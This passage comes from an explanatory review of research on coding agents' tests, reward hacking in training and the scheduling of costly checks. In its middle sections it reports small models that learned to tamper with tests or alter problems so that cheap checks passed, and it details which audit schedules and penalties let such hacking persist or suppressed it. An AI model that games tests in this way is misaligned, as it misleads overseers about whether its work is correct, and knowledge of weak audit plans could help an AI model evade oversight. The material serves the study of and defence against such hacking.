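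In everyday projects, agents often write the tests that accompany their code. *All Smoke, No Alarm* examined 86,156 test files from agents' pull requests, most of them by OpenAI Codex, between December 2024 and July 2025. In 80.2 per cent of the files, the agent had added only weak checks of the program's results or none. This figure overstates the problem because files that agents edited may already have contained strong checks. The range of 18 to 67 per cent mentioned earlier allows a fairer comparison because it covers only new files, with OpenAI Codex at the bottom and Claude Code at the top. Even a strong check can be written with the wrong expected result.

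The researchers suggest that training rewards agents more for writing something that looks like a test than for working out what the program should do. That would fit the theory, but they have no data on how the agents were trained. The difference between agents could also come from the kinds of work people gave them.

Reviewers don't seem to give much weight to the strength of the tests. Projects merged 59.7 per cent of pull requests with several kinds of strong check and 72.6 per cent of those with only weak checks, but the pull requests with strong checks were also much larger. After adjusting for size and other differences, several kinds of strong check were associated with 28 per cent higher odds of a merge, equivalent to a rise in probability from 72.6 to about 77 per cent.

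Agents also tend to write tests late. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) studied 5,439 SWE-bench Verified patches in which agents had changed tests and the order of the edits was known. In 52 per cent of them, the agent made its last necessary change to the code before writing any of the tests that remained in the patch. Only 8.7 per cent of the patches had a record of a test failing before the fix and passing afterwards. An agent that hasn't seen its test fail before the fix may not notice that the test would pass even with the bug present.

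*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found this problem in agents' fixes for slow programs. In 17 of 28 merged fixes with tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code. When the researchers timed 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the promised improvement, while nine made no significant difference or made the program slower.

Merge rates can be misleading too. In the same study, projects merged 41 per cent of agents' performance fixes and 80 per cent of people's. But people often merge their own changes. Somebody other than the author merged 39 per cent of agents' fixes and 35 per cent of people's.

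### More code, but little more finished software

Fiona Chen and James Stratton, economists at Harvard, studied whether the extra code that agents write leads to more finished work. They used records from Jellyfish, which sells tools for tracking software teams, and compared firms that adopted coding agents at different times. Their study covers 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The figures below come from Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), which quotes a report by Ars Technica.

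| Measure | Change after adopting agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Commits | +20% |
| Pull requests | +23% |
| Time from opening a pull request to merging it | +49% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% |
| Share of workers who review code | +14% |
| Completed issues and larger features | no significant change |

Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) adds that the estimates rule out an increase in completed work of more than 12 per cent, but not a smaller one. Reviewers requested changes to about 25 per cent of pull requests, up from 13 per cent, although their average size did not change significantly.

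More requests for changes could mean that agents write worse code or that reviewers have become stricter. One engineer interviewed for the study said their firm had begun to require senior approval for AI-generated code after such code caused outages. Company targets can also encourage people to submit more changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

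Jellyfish, writing about a preliminary version of the study with 500 firms, said code quality did not seem to be suffering. It suggested that other stages of the work, such as deciding what to build, may limit output, or that firms may be giving agents mostly low-risk tasks. Jellyfish sells tools for managing these problems, but its explanations are plausible, and the published figures can't rule them out.

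*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also found that more code led to much smaller gains in finished software. The number of new apps rose moderately across four major app marketplaces, but total use did not increase. The paper estimates an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, so if AI effort became 10 per cent cheaper relative to human effort, firms would use only about 2.5 per cent more of it for each unit of human effort. As long as people still have to specify, review and release the software, their limited time could hold back output even if agents' code were as good as human code.

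## Training experiments on spending a limited number of costly checks

When people can review only some of an agent's work, someone has to choose which parts they read. A laboratory faces the same choice in training when a strong check is too expensive to run on every rollout. In the LeetCode experiment described earlier, Li and colleagues audited a random third of the accepted rollouts, and the model hacked about as often as it did without audits. With the same penalty and about half as many audits, they nearly eliminated hacking by choosing the rollouts differently.

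Their experiments help to separate cost from strength, because the strong check stays the same while the number of times it runs changes.

### Selection and correction

An audit plan specifies which accepted rollouts to audit (selection) and what reward to give a hack that an audit catches (correction).

Li and colleagues compared plans in two environments. In LeetCode, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved programming problems, and its hacks interfered with the tests. In Countdown-Code, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and its hacks altered the problem. In both environments, the strong check tested whether an answer solved the original problem.

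Each training step produced 256 rollouts, with 16 per problem in LeetCode and 8 per problem in Countdown-Code. Training ran for 40 steps, starting from models that already hacked in about a quarter of their rollouts.

In the most successful plan, the software runs the cheap check on every rollout and counts the passes in each group. It then audits every pass in the group with the fewest, moves on to the group with the next fewest, and stops when it has audited a set share of all the passes in that training step. The share was 33 per cent in LeetCode and 28 per cent in Countdown-Code. A caught hack gets 2*b* − *a*, where *a* is the reward for passing and *b* is the reward for an ordinary failure.

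### Why groups with few passes come first

A pass earns a larger advantage when few other rollouts in its group pass. Suppose *k* of the *K* rollouts in a group pass the cheap check and all the others earn *b*. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, each pass has the advantage

√[(*K* − 1)(*K* − *k*) / (*Kk*)].

The formula gives the same result for correct work and hacks because the cheap check can't distinguish between them. The table shows the results for three groups of 16 in which every pass is a hack.

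| Passes in the group | Advantage of each hack | Total push towards hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 6.71 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 6.71 |

If a training step contained only these groups, the total push towards hacking would be about 17. Auditing the groups with one and four passes takes five audits. If the penalty reverses the push from each audited group, the total becomes −3.75 − 6.71 + 6.71 = −3.75, and the step discourages hacking. Auditing only the group with twelve passes instead takes twelve audits and, under the same assumption, leaves a total of +3.75, so the step still encourages hacking.

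Audits of groups with few passes also caught more hacks. In the first five steps of the LeetCode runs, 55 to 63 per cent of these audits found a hack, compared with 44 to 46 per cent when the software took the groups in random order. This is probably because the model can seldom pass a hard problem honestly, so the few passes in that problem's group are more often hacks.

Li and colleagues prove that this order minimizes the total push towards hacking among plans that select whole groups by their number of passes and use one fixed penalty. The proof assumes that an audit is worth at least as much in a group with few passes as in a group with many. This assumption holds less well as hacking spreads. In LeetCode runs with a lighter penalty, the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80 per cent, and by then the groups with the fewest passes contained no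 more hacks than random groups.

### Cancelling the push or reversing it

The obvious correction is to treat a caught hack like any other failure. Suppose four of the 16 rollouts for a LeetCode problem are hacks, audits catch all four, and the other 12 fail without hacking.

| Treatment of the hacks | Reward for each hack | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
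| No audit | 3.5 | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| Same reward as a failure (*b*) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty (2*b* − *a*) | −2.5 | −1.68 | +0.56 |

With a reward of 0.5, all 16 rollouts score the same, so the group has no effect on the model, while hacks in unaudited groups still receive positive advantages. With a reward of −2.5, the group discourages hacking exactly as strongly as it would have encouraged it.

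Dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages for any reward below 0.5 in this group. In line with this, a single run with a penalty of only −0.25 also suppressed hacking. But the size of the penalty matters in a group that also contains correct answers.

### Results in LeetCode

The table shows the share of rollouts that were hacks in the last ten of the 40 steps. Each of the first five rows is a single run, and each of the last two covers three runs.

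| Groups audited | Reward for a caught hack | Hacks in the last ten steps | Number of audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% | 0 |
| All | 0.5 | 3% | 5,161 |
| Eight random groups per step | 0.5 | 42% | 4,069 |
| Eight groups with fewest passes | 0.5 | 46% | 3,348 |
| Eight groups with fewest passes | −2.5 | 0.04% | 1,779 |
| Random order, a third of passes | −2.5 | 36–52% | 2,451–2,714 |
| Fewest passes first, a third of passes | −2.5 | 0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |

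Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first failed when a caught hack earned the same reward as a failure, and giving caught hacks a harsher penalty failed when the groups were audited in random order. Combining the two worked. It also required fewer audits as training went on, because the audit budget was a share of the passes and the number of passes fell as hacks disappeared.

Even a full audit did not reliably eliminate hacks when a caught hack earned the same reward as a failure. In three later runs of this kind, between 1 and 21 per cent of rollouts late in training were still hacks. In three runs that combined a full audit with the penalty of −2.5, none were. This agrees with the earlier calculation that a model gains nothing by giving up a hack if an honest failure earns the same reward.

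Counting only successful hacks understates how often the models interfered with the tests. In the runs with random order, they did so in 84 to 95 per cent of late rollouts, including many with correct solutions. On new problems, these models produced successful hacks in 32 per cent of responses in the hardest third and 2 per cent in the easiest, although they interfered with the tests in at least 94 per cent of responses in both. A laboratory that measured hacking only on easy problems would have missed most of it. The strong check judged only whether the solution worked, so it didn't penalize interference itself.

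Li and colleagues also tried to predict each outcome before training by calculating the total push towards or away from hacking on about 1,000 problems. The direction of the push correctly predicted the result in 33 of 39 runs. They had recorded 16 of those predictions in advance, and 13 were right. The size of the push was less informative. For example, a more elaborate plan that audited parts of groups produced a stronger calculated push against hacking but left more hacking in training.

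### How small the budget can be

In LeetCode, auditing a fifth of the passes cut hacks to between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of late rollouts in two runs. When only a tenth were audited, hacks stayed at 40 and 45 per cent, because the few audited groups could not outweigh the rest. Whether the same strong check worked therefore depended on how often it ran, as the argument from cost to drift requires. But random audits failed even when they ran more often than targeted audits needed to, so a laboratory that knows only how many audits it can run can't tell whether they will work.

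In one run, multiplying the corrections by 3.1 made the smaller budget work by giving each audited group a larger effect. The run needed only 456 audits for 10,240 rollouts. The researchers applied the multiplier to the advantages after dividing them by the standard deviation, so the division could not undo it.

Starting audits later may mean that more are needed. In one run, Li and colleagues began auditing at step 120 instead of step 80. They audited a fifth of the passes, starting with the groups that had the fewest passes, and 31 per cent of late rollouts were still hacks.

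### Where division by the standard deviation misleads

Random audits failed with the penalty of −2.5 because the deterrence condition requires an audit rate above 50 per cent at that penalty, and the trial used 33 per cent. The condition assumes that every hack is equally likely to be audited, so audits that start with the groups that have the fewest passes can succeed at rates below 50 per cent. A model applies the same hacking habit to many problems, so strong training pressure against it in some groups can outweigh weaker pressure towards it in others.

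A penalty of −11.5 should lower the required audit rate to 20 per cent. Yet hacking persisted in both runs that used this penalty and audited whole groups at random at a 40 per cent rate. When the researchers instead audited individual passes at the same rate, hacking nearly disappeared in one run and reached 14 per cent in the other.

The results differ because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If the software audits a whole group of hacks and failures, this rescaling makes a penalty of −11.5 no stronger than one of −2.5, so the 40 per cent of groups that push against hacking can't outweigh the 60 per cent that push towards it. If the software catches only one hack in a group, the extreme reward makes the standard deviation much larger, which shrinks the positive advantages of the group's uncaught hacks. Without the division, both ways of choosing what to audit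 would have the same average effect on an update.

A harsh penalty also could not make up for a small budget in the plan that began with few passes. With a penalty of −11.5 and a budget of a tenth of the passes, hacks fell to 2 per cent of rollouts around steps 16 to 20, then rose to 10 per cent by the end. When the researchers continued the run, hacks reached 45 per cent within ten more steps.

### Corrections that imitate a full audit

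Statisticians usually handle a sample by adjusting it to represent the whole. Inverse-probability weighting does this for audits by enlarging each correction to make up for the hacks that escape. In Countdown-Code, a pass earns 1.2 and a full audit would give each hack −0.8, a reduction of 2. If each pass has a 28 per cent chance of an audit, a caught hack loses 2/0.28, or about 7.14, and ends up with −5.94. The average over caught and uncaught hacks is

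0.72 × 1.2 + 0.28 × (−5.94) = −0.8.

Dividing by the standard deviation also undermines this method. In a group of eight with one caught hack, three uncaught hacks and four honest failures, the caught hack's advantage is −2.42, and no penalty could push it below −2.47. Each uncaught hack gets +0.59, more than the +0.17 for each honest failure. In single runs, the hack rate under this method ended at 19 per cent with the division and under 1 per cent without it.

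Nazmus Sakib, Sadif Ahmed and Nafiu Rahman proposed a way around the problem in a blog post of 23 October 2026, *Audit the group, not the patch*. Their method corrects the advantages after the division. If the software audits a group with probability *q*, the corrected advantage in an audited group is

cheap advantage + (full-audit advantage − cheap advantage)/*q*.

Unaudited groups keep the advantages from the cheap check. In the earlier example with four hacks and twelve failures, a one-in-four chance of an audit would give each hack an advantage of +1.68 when the group isn't audited and −11.74 when it is. The average is −1.68, the same as under a full audit, but the advantages in an audited group are seven times as large.

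Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman tested the calculation on a fixed set of attempts at software tasks, without training a model. They aimed more audits at groups with more passes to make the estimate less noisy. Li and colleagues instead start with the groups that have the fewest passes, and they then used both corrections in training. The table shows their results in Countdown-Code, with accuracy on new problems compared with the plan that audits the groups with the fewest passes first.

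| Method | Hacks in the last ten steps | Accuracy on new problems | Number of audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest passes first | below 1% | – | about 1,400 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | below 1% | 6.1 to 11.8 points lower | 1,225–1,355 |
| Group correction | 0.4–2.2% | 8.0 to 11.5 points lower | 1,429 in one run |
| Group correction, more audits where few pass | 0.3% | 1.2 points lower | 1,498 |
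| Full audit | below 2% | between 2.1 points higher and 2.2 lower | 4,931–5,089 |

The fourth row comes from a single run, while the other methods had three each. All of them suppressed hacking or nearly did, so the hack rate alone gives little reason to choose between them. The plan that starts with few passes kept accuracy within about two points of what a full audit achieved, using 28 per cent of the audits.

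The group correction is meant to produce the same average update as a full audit, which did not reduce accuracy. The accuracy lost with the group correction must therefore come from the randomness of the audits. Directing more of the audits to groups with few passes recovered most of that accuracy, but the researchers chose the audit rates using 5,250 strong-check results that aren't included in the run's total.

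In LeetCode, the group correction did about as well as starting with few passes. In one run with a budget of a tenth, it suppressed hacking where the uncorrected plan failed to. Accuracy in LeetCode barely changed even when hacking was widespread, so a loss like the one in Countdown-Code would probably not show up there.

Some of these runs also drifted in a way that the main measures did not capture. After one run with the group correction, 23 per cent of answers to new problems were unusable, almost all because they hit the length limit. Letting the cut-off answers continue to twice the limit made only 7 of 1,863 correct.

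### Changing the update instead of the reward

Moya and colleagues use audits to change the model's update rather than its rewards. They estimate from the audited rollouts which change to the model would make hacks less likely, then remove the part of that change that would affect the overall acceptance rate. For instance, if moving east raises acceptance and moving south-west reduces hacks, the correction keeps only the southward part. At least for a small update, acceptance then rises as fast as it would without the correction, while the accepted work shifts from hacks to correct answers.

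One experiment tested the correction on a language model with half a billion parameters that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The basic check looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt included a wrong answer that would pass. With ordinary GRPO, 99.4 per cent of the model's answers passed the check and 2.2 per cent were correct. With the correction, 97.2 per cent were correct when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2 per cent when a random quarter were audited.

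Li and colleagues got much worse results in Countdown-Code. The original method ruined their model in a single step, so they adapted it to their optimizer. Hacks then rose to 65 per cent of late rollouts, but only to 15 per cent when they omitted the step that protects the acceptance rate. This isn't a decisive test, because they ran each version only once and the adaptation loses the original mathematical guarantees. The results do suggest that leaving the rewards unchanged is a weakness, since every update continues to reinforce uncaught hacks.

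### When the strong check really is expensive

Li and colleagues' strong checks were inexpensive, so they could label every rollout and measure hacking exactly. At the $50 per human review assumed in the opening budget, a full audit in Countdown-Code would cost about $250,000 and the plan that starts with few passes about $70,000. But human reviewers would make mistakes, and the analysis assumes that the strong check makes none. A model could learn to exploit a reviewer's blind spots just as it exploits gaps in the tests. The experiments also used only small models and 40 training steps, so they can't show whether hacking would return later or whether the same plan works for a large repository agent.

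In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that propose changes to machine-learning programs. Checking whether a change helps takes a lot of computing, because it requires training and evaluating another model. The researchers trained a critic, a language model that reads a description of the current program and the proposed change and predicts whether the result will be better, the same or worse. A critic with 9 billion parameters was right 60.7 per cent of the time, and one with 35 billion was right 63.3 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much more general model, was right 46.6 per cent of the time.

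During the agent's training, the critic's confident predictions served as rewards, and only the uncertain cases needed a real experiment. This allowed 2.75 times as many updates for the same number of experiments, which implies that about 36 per cent of the proposals needed an experiment.

The critic learned from the results of about 28,000 real experiments, which offset part of the saving. If each proposal saves 0.64 of an experiment, training with the critic would have to cover about 44,000 proposals to save that many experiments, unless the laboratory already had those results or could use the critic in many projects.

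Selecting uncertain cases has a different weakness from selecting groups with few passes. If the critic is confidently wrong about a kind of proposal, those proposals earn a reward without being tested in a real experiment, and the agent could learn to make more of them. Randomly auditing a few of the confident predictions would reveal such errors, but would use up some of the experiments saved.

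### How many cheap checks to run for each costly one

If a laboratory needs an average score, it can use many quick checks, such as tests, to improve an estimate from a few laborious ones, such as human reviews. Suppose people review 100 of an agent's changes and approve 35 per cent. The tests pass 60 per cent of those changes but only 50 per cent of a much larger sample, so the reviewers probably saw an unusually good selection and the estimate should come down. If approval rates tend to move half as much as test pass rates, the adjusted estimate is 35 − 0.5 × (60 − 50) = 30 per cent.

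This technique is called a control variate. The tests are used to correct for chance variation in the sample, not to define good work, so a consistent bias in them largely cancels out. By contrast, an agent rewarded for its test results learns to do whatever scores well on the tests.

The best mix depends on how much each check costs and how closely the two sets of results agree. Let *r* be the correlation between them. Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula from earlier work by Peherstorfer and colleagues:

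cheap checks per costly check = √[(cost of costly / cost of cheap) × *r*²/(1 − *r*²)].

If the answer is below 1, the cheap results aren't worth using. The table assumes that each review costs $50, each test costs 50 cents, and the budget is $10,000. The last column shows how many reviews would give an equally precise average without any tests.

| Correlation *r* | Tests per review | Reviews | Tests | Equivalent number of reviews |
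|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 21 | 166 | 3,420 | 723 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 189 | 1,090 | 238 |
| 0.17 | 2 | 197 | 340 | 199 |

The whole budget would buy 200 reviews if none of it went to tests. At a correlation of 0.9, combining tests and reviews is as precise as 723 reviews alone, which would cost about $36,000. At a correlation of 0.17, the tests add nothing useful.

Liu and colleagues applied the technique to policy gradients, the averages that determine a training update. They trained a robot arm to pick up a cube, using a simulator as the cheap source of data and the physical robot as the costly one, with four real attempts before each update. Success rose from 40 to 92 per cent when they combined real attempts with simulation, and to 55 per cent with real attempts alone. They used a fixed mix because simulation was almost free. They tested the formula separately in simulated walking tasks,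 where it improved on training with costly data alone in all 16 settings.

The same idea would work for a coding agent only if its test results correlated usefully with the costly check. On the robot arm, the correlation was about 0.17 when the researchers compared individual moments and 0.6 when they compared whole attempts. The difference arose because the simulated and real arms grasped the cube at different times. The researchers repeatedly estimated the correlation during training and ignored the simulator whenever the evidence for a correlation was too weak. Without such safeguards, the adjustment often made the updates noisier.

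Training on the tests can lower the correlation between passing them and being correct. In the earlier example based on Moya and colleagues' theory, acceptance rose from 60 to 90 per cent while correctness fell from 48 to 45 per cent. If the tests accept all correct work, the correlation falls from 0.78 to 0.30. At a cost ratio of 100, the best number of tests per costly check then falls from about 13 to 3. A laboratory that measured the correlation only once, before training, would keep relying on tests that had become much less informative.

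### How audits age

Even an accurate check can appear to get worse as the model improves. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies checks that cover only one of a task's several requirements. Suppose a change to the online shop is acceptable only if the total is right and the code reuses the existing discount function. A laboratory has a check for the total and evaluates that check by how well it separates acceptable changes from unacceptable ones.

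Early in training, most unacceptable changes have the wrong total, so the check does well. Later, the agent usually gets the total right and most failures involve duplicated code. The check can't separate these from acceptable changes, and was never meant to. If *q* is the share of failures that already satisfy the requirement, a perfect check for that requirement has an AUC of

1 − *q*/2.

As *q* rises from 0.2 to 0.9, this measure of ranking accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.55, little better than random guessing, even though the check still makes no errors on what it tests.

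Cieślak and Łubiński observed this with a check of whether answers to school mathematics problems were in the right format. As the model learned the format, *q* rose from 0.16 to 0.96 and the check's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51. The check could still identify badly formatted answers almost perfectly.

A laboratory that misread this fall might retrain the check on the model's current output. The researchers tested such retraining on AI-generated designs for processing heart recordings, which had to stay within limits on time and memory. A check for those limits initially predicted whether designs met them with an AUC of 1.00. After the researchers retrained it on recent designs to predict overall success, its AUC for the limits fell to about 0.9 for one kind of check and between 0.52 and 0.57 for another. When they used the retrained checks to choose among 16 designs, the chosen designs broke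 the limits more often.

In one setting, retraining a check with labels for the right requirement still lowered its AUC to 0.77, because the recent designs contained too few violations to learn from. Adding an equal number of designs from the original model restored the AUC to 1.00. The checks were small conventional models and the retraining experiment covered only one task, so a language model used as a judge might forget either less or more.

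Finding fresh examples becomes expensive for the same reason. To collect 100 failures of one requirement from a random sample of all failures, reviewers would need to label about 119 failures when *q* is 0.16 and 2,500 when it is 0.96. At $50 each, the cost would rise from about $6,000 to $125,000. Keeping labelled failures from earlier in training avoids most of this expense, but they can't include hacks that first appear later, so some audits must still cover the model's current work.

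## Studies and practice of scheduling costly checks while an agent works

A team that uses a coding agent for everyday work also has to ration costly checks. It usually can't change the model's rewards, but it can choose the order in which checks run, which changes to check, and when the agent should stop.

### Which check to run first

Suppose every change to the online shop must pass three checks, and testing stops at the first failure. The first check is a linter, a program that looks for style problems and common mistakes.

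| Check | Time | Chance of rejection | Time divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linter | 5 s | 10% | 50 s |
| Unit tests | 60 s | 30% | 200 s |
| End-to-end run | 1,200 s | 15% | 8,000 s |

If check A takes time *c<sub>A</sub>* and rejects a share *p<sub>A</sub>* of changes, running A before B takes *c<sub>A</sub>* + (1 − *p<sub>A</sub>*)*c<sub>B</sub>* on average. Running B first takes *c<sub>B</sub>* + (1 − *p<sub>B</sub>*)*c<sub>A</sub>*. The first total is smaller when

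*c<sub>A</sub>*/*p<sub>A</sub>* < *c<sub>B</sub>*/*p<sub>B</sub>*.

The same comparison applies to every neighbouring pair, so independent checks should run in increasing order of running time divided by chance of rejection. In that order, the shop's checks take an average of 5 + 0.9 × 60 + 0.63 × 1,200 = 815 seconds, compared with 1,254 seconds in the reverse order.

The efficient order also means that the costly check, the end-to-end run, gives the agent feedback least often. The linter checks every change, but only 63 per cent reach the end-to-end run, so an agent sees an end-to-end failure on about 9 per cent of its changes, compared with 15 per cent in the reverse order. If the agent repairs each failure and resubmits, every change the team accepts has still passed the end-to-end run. In training, the agent does not resubmit, and a rollout that fails the linter gets no reward even if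 customers could have used the feature.

Check results are seldom independent in practice, so the rule should use each check's chance of rejecting changes that passed the earlier ones. If the unit tests already catch most of what the end-to-end run would reject, that run might reject only 5 per cent of the remaining changes. Each rejection would then take 24,000 seconds of testing on average, or nearly seven hours. A team might want to drop the run to save that time, but it would then miss the faults that no other check catches.

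Google's AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves programs by proposing and scoring many variants, supports checking them in stages. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* describes a first stage that looks for syntax errors and security violations without running the program's core logic. Variants that fail this stage skip the more resource-intensive verification and performance tests. For the verification stage, Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends giving partial credit based on the share of tests a variant passes.

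The first stage can also be a few runs of the costly check itself. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) used OpenEvolve, an open-source agent inspired by AlphaEvolve, to improve the prompts of AI judges. OpenEvolve tried each new prompt twice on one recorded agent session, and only prompts that scored above 0.01 went on to five trials on each of 15 sessions. The first stage therefore needed two judgements instead of 75. Its threshold was so low that it removed little except broken prompts and was unlikely to discard a good one.

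*HarnessPAI* (2026) uses a similar sequence for programs that operate in physical environments. The harness first confirms that new code runs, then tests the repair in three settings where the previous version failed. If the repair works there, the harness tests it on the full training set, because a repair aimed at three cases can break others.

### Testing several changes at once

In the shop example, the end-to-end run accounts for 756 of the 815 seconds even in the best order. One way to reduce this is to test *n* changes together. If the combined version passes, one run has covered them all, and if it fails, the team tests each change separately. When each change has an independent probability *q* of being faulty, the average number of runs per change is

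1/*n* + 1 − (1 − *q*)*<sup>n</sup>*.

| Share of faulty changes (*q*) | Runs per change in batches of 5 | Best batch size | Runs per change at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25 | 11 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.43 | 5 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 4 | 0.59 |
| 20% | 0.87 | 3 | 0.82 |
| 30% | 1.03 | 3 | 0.99 |

Testing changes in batches saves more than half of the runs when 5 per cent of changes are faulty, but almost none when 30 per cent are. Above about 31 per cent, testing each change separately always takes fewer runs. Agents working on hard tasks can easily exceed that rate. In *FeatureArc*, only about half of the stages passed the hidden tests. At that failure rate, batches of five would need about 17 per cent more runs than separate testing.

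The formula also assumes that changes don't interact and that the test is reliable. Two discount features might each work alone but fail together, and one random failure in a batch of five triggers five more runs. Batching also delays feedback because the agent has to wait for the rest of the batch, and a failure doesn't show which change caused it.

*Risk-Aware Batch Testing for Performance Regression Detection* (2026) cites a study of 285 million test results from Chromium, the open-source browser project, in which testing changes in batches cut execution time by up to 98 per cent without reducing the accuracy of failure detection. Savings that large are possible only when failures are rare. The paper criticises fixed batch sizes for ignoring differences in risk between changes and proposes basing batches on predicted risk.

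For example, suppose 16 of 20 changes each have a 1 per cent chance of being faulty and the other four each have a 21 per cent chance, an average of 5 per cent. Testing them in four batches of five, each with one risky change, needs about 8.8 runs. Testing the risky changes separately and the others in two batches of eight needs about 7.2 runs. It also gives a separate result for each risky change immediately.

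### Checking only some of an agent's steps

A mistaken step early in a session can waste many later ones, so some researchers check an agent's actions before it carries them out. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) had an agent propose several options for its next action, used a language model to score them, and carried out the highest-scoring one. In their first experiments, MiniMax-M2.7 both proposed and scored the actions on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

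| When the check ran | Share of steps checked | Tasks solved | Cost compared with no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every step, three candidates | 100% | 76.2% | 2.16 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| While exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| While writing the fix | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| While validating the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| While closing out the task | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |
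| Agent told of the check, three candidates | 99% | 70.2% | 1.40 |
| Agent told of the check, five candidates | 99% | 69.2% | 1.97 |

The first row is the average of three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and every other row is a single run. None of the gains is larger than that standard deviation, so the table is weak evidence about which steps to check. The costs for particular phases also exclude the cost of running the model that classified each step.

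The loss of five to six points when the agent knew about the check is harder to attribute to chance. But in those runs the agent also had to propose varied alternatives, and it switched between exploring and fixing at different times than usual. Having to propose alternatives may have disrupted its work, whether or not knowing about the check made a difference.

Zou and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to schedule checks. It scored the agent's proposed action, and only a low score triggered a request for alternatives. With this check, MiniMax-M2.7 solved 77.2 per cent of tasks, up from 75.5 per cent, at 1.09 times the cost. The check ran on 3.4 per cent of steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose actions were not in the training data, improved from 72.6 to 74.3 per cent at 1.13 times the cost. These costs exclude running the small model. The DeepSeek result is somewhat better evidence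 because the researchers tuned the MiniMax threshold on 202 of the benchmark's tasks.

With one version of the check, the agent solved 72.3 per cent of those 202 tasks when the check ran on only 0.5 per cent of steps, its best result, and 67.2 per cent when it ran on every step. Running this check rarely therefore had a benefit besides lower cost. The check was trained on varied actions by weak and strong models, but during a session it was used to choose among very similar proposals from one model. A check that can't rank such proposals reliably will sometimes replace a good action with a worse one, and running it more often creates more chances for this to happen.

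### Choosing among finished attempts

An agent can also attempt a task several times and submit the best result, but choosing that result can take a large share of the tokens. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a workflow in which writing 16 attempts at a task took about 850,000 tokens and choosing among them took about 1,035,000. A language model read every attempt and discarded half, the harness ran existing and newly generated tests on the rest, and the model's scores determined the final choice.

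This workflow runs the check that uses the most tokens first. Han and colleagues replaced that first reading with a filter that compares the agent's hidden states, the internal numbers its model computes as it works, with those from past successes and failures. Because the model has already computed these numbers, the filter uses no further tokens. A language model still makes the final choice, but it reads only the attempts that remain after the tests.

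| Agent | Tokens spent on choosing, before → after | Tasks solved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview | 1,035,000 → 392,000 | 59.3% → 60.1% |
| R2EGym-32B | 600,000 → 305,000 | 46.6% → 47.7% |
| CWM | 930,000 → 467,000 | 54.2% → 54.2% |

This cuts the cost of choosing among DeepSWE-Preview's attempts by 62 per cent, or the combined cost of writing and choosing by about 34 per cent. The method requires access to the model's hidden states, which companies that sell closed models don't normally provide.

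Much simpler filters sometimes did nearly as well. The new filter kept a correct attempt in 97.7 per cent of the DeepSWE-Preview tasks that had at least one, while discarding half the attempts at random kept one in 93.2 per cent. For R2EGym-32B, keeping the attempts with the fewest steps led to 47.6 per cent of tasks being solved, practically the same as with the new filter. For DeepSWE-Preview, the same rule led to 58.4 per cent, clearly worse than with the new filter.

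Simple alternatives also matter when a system chooses among several checks. *ROUTEAUDIT* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied routers, which decide separately for each question which checks to run. It used 1,319 school mathematics problems, with up to three AI checks available. In three of four settings, a single check chosen in advance on other problems matched the accuracy of the full set with half to two thirds fewer calls. None of the 480 routers trained for the study improved on the best fixed choice at the study's main price.

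The checks made many of the same mistakes, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.88 for the pairs Hu and colleagues measured. If two checks each miss 20 per cent of faults independently, both miss only 4 per cent. At a correlation of 0.88, both miss about 18 per cent, so the second check adds almost nothing. The checks also had little room to improve results, because the larger of the two models that wrote the answers was right 89.3 per cent of the time by itself. All the checks together raised this to at most 89.8 per cent.

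The study used small models, and none of its checks ran a program. A compiler and a browser test usually fail for different reasons, so they should overlap less than three language-model judgements of the same answers. The statistical tests would also have missed a true three-point gain more than half the time, and the data do not rule out a gain of up to 4.5 points from an ideal router.

### When the agent should stop

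Agents often keep working after their own tests pass. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) recorded about 6,000 runs by eight open models, then applied the benchmark's hidden tests to intermediate versions of the code. This let them calculate what each run would have cost and achieved if it had stopped earlier.

With a simple harness called mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands after its first passing test. The work after that test accounted for 42 per cent of the cost of those runs, and in at least 80 per cent of them the agent submitted the code it had when that test passed. With SWE-agent, a more elaborate harness, the work after the first passing test accounted for 66 per cent of the cost.

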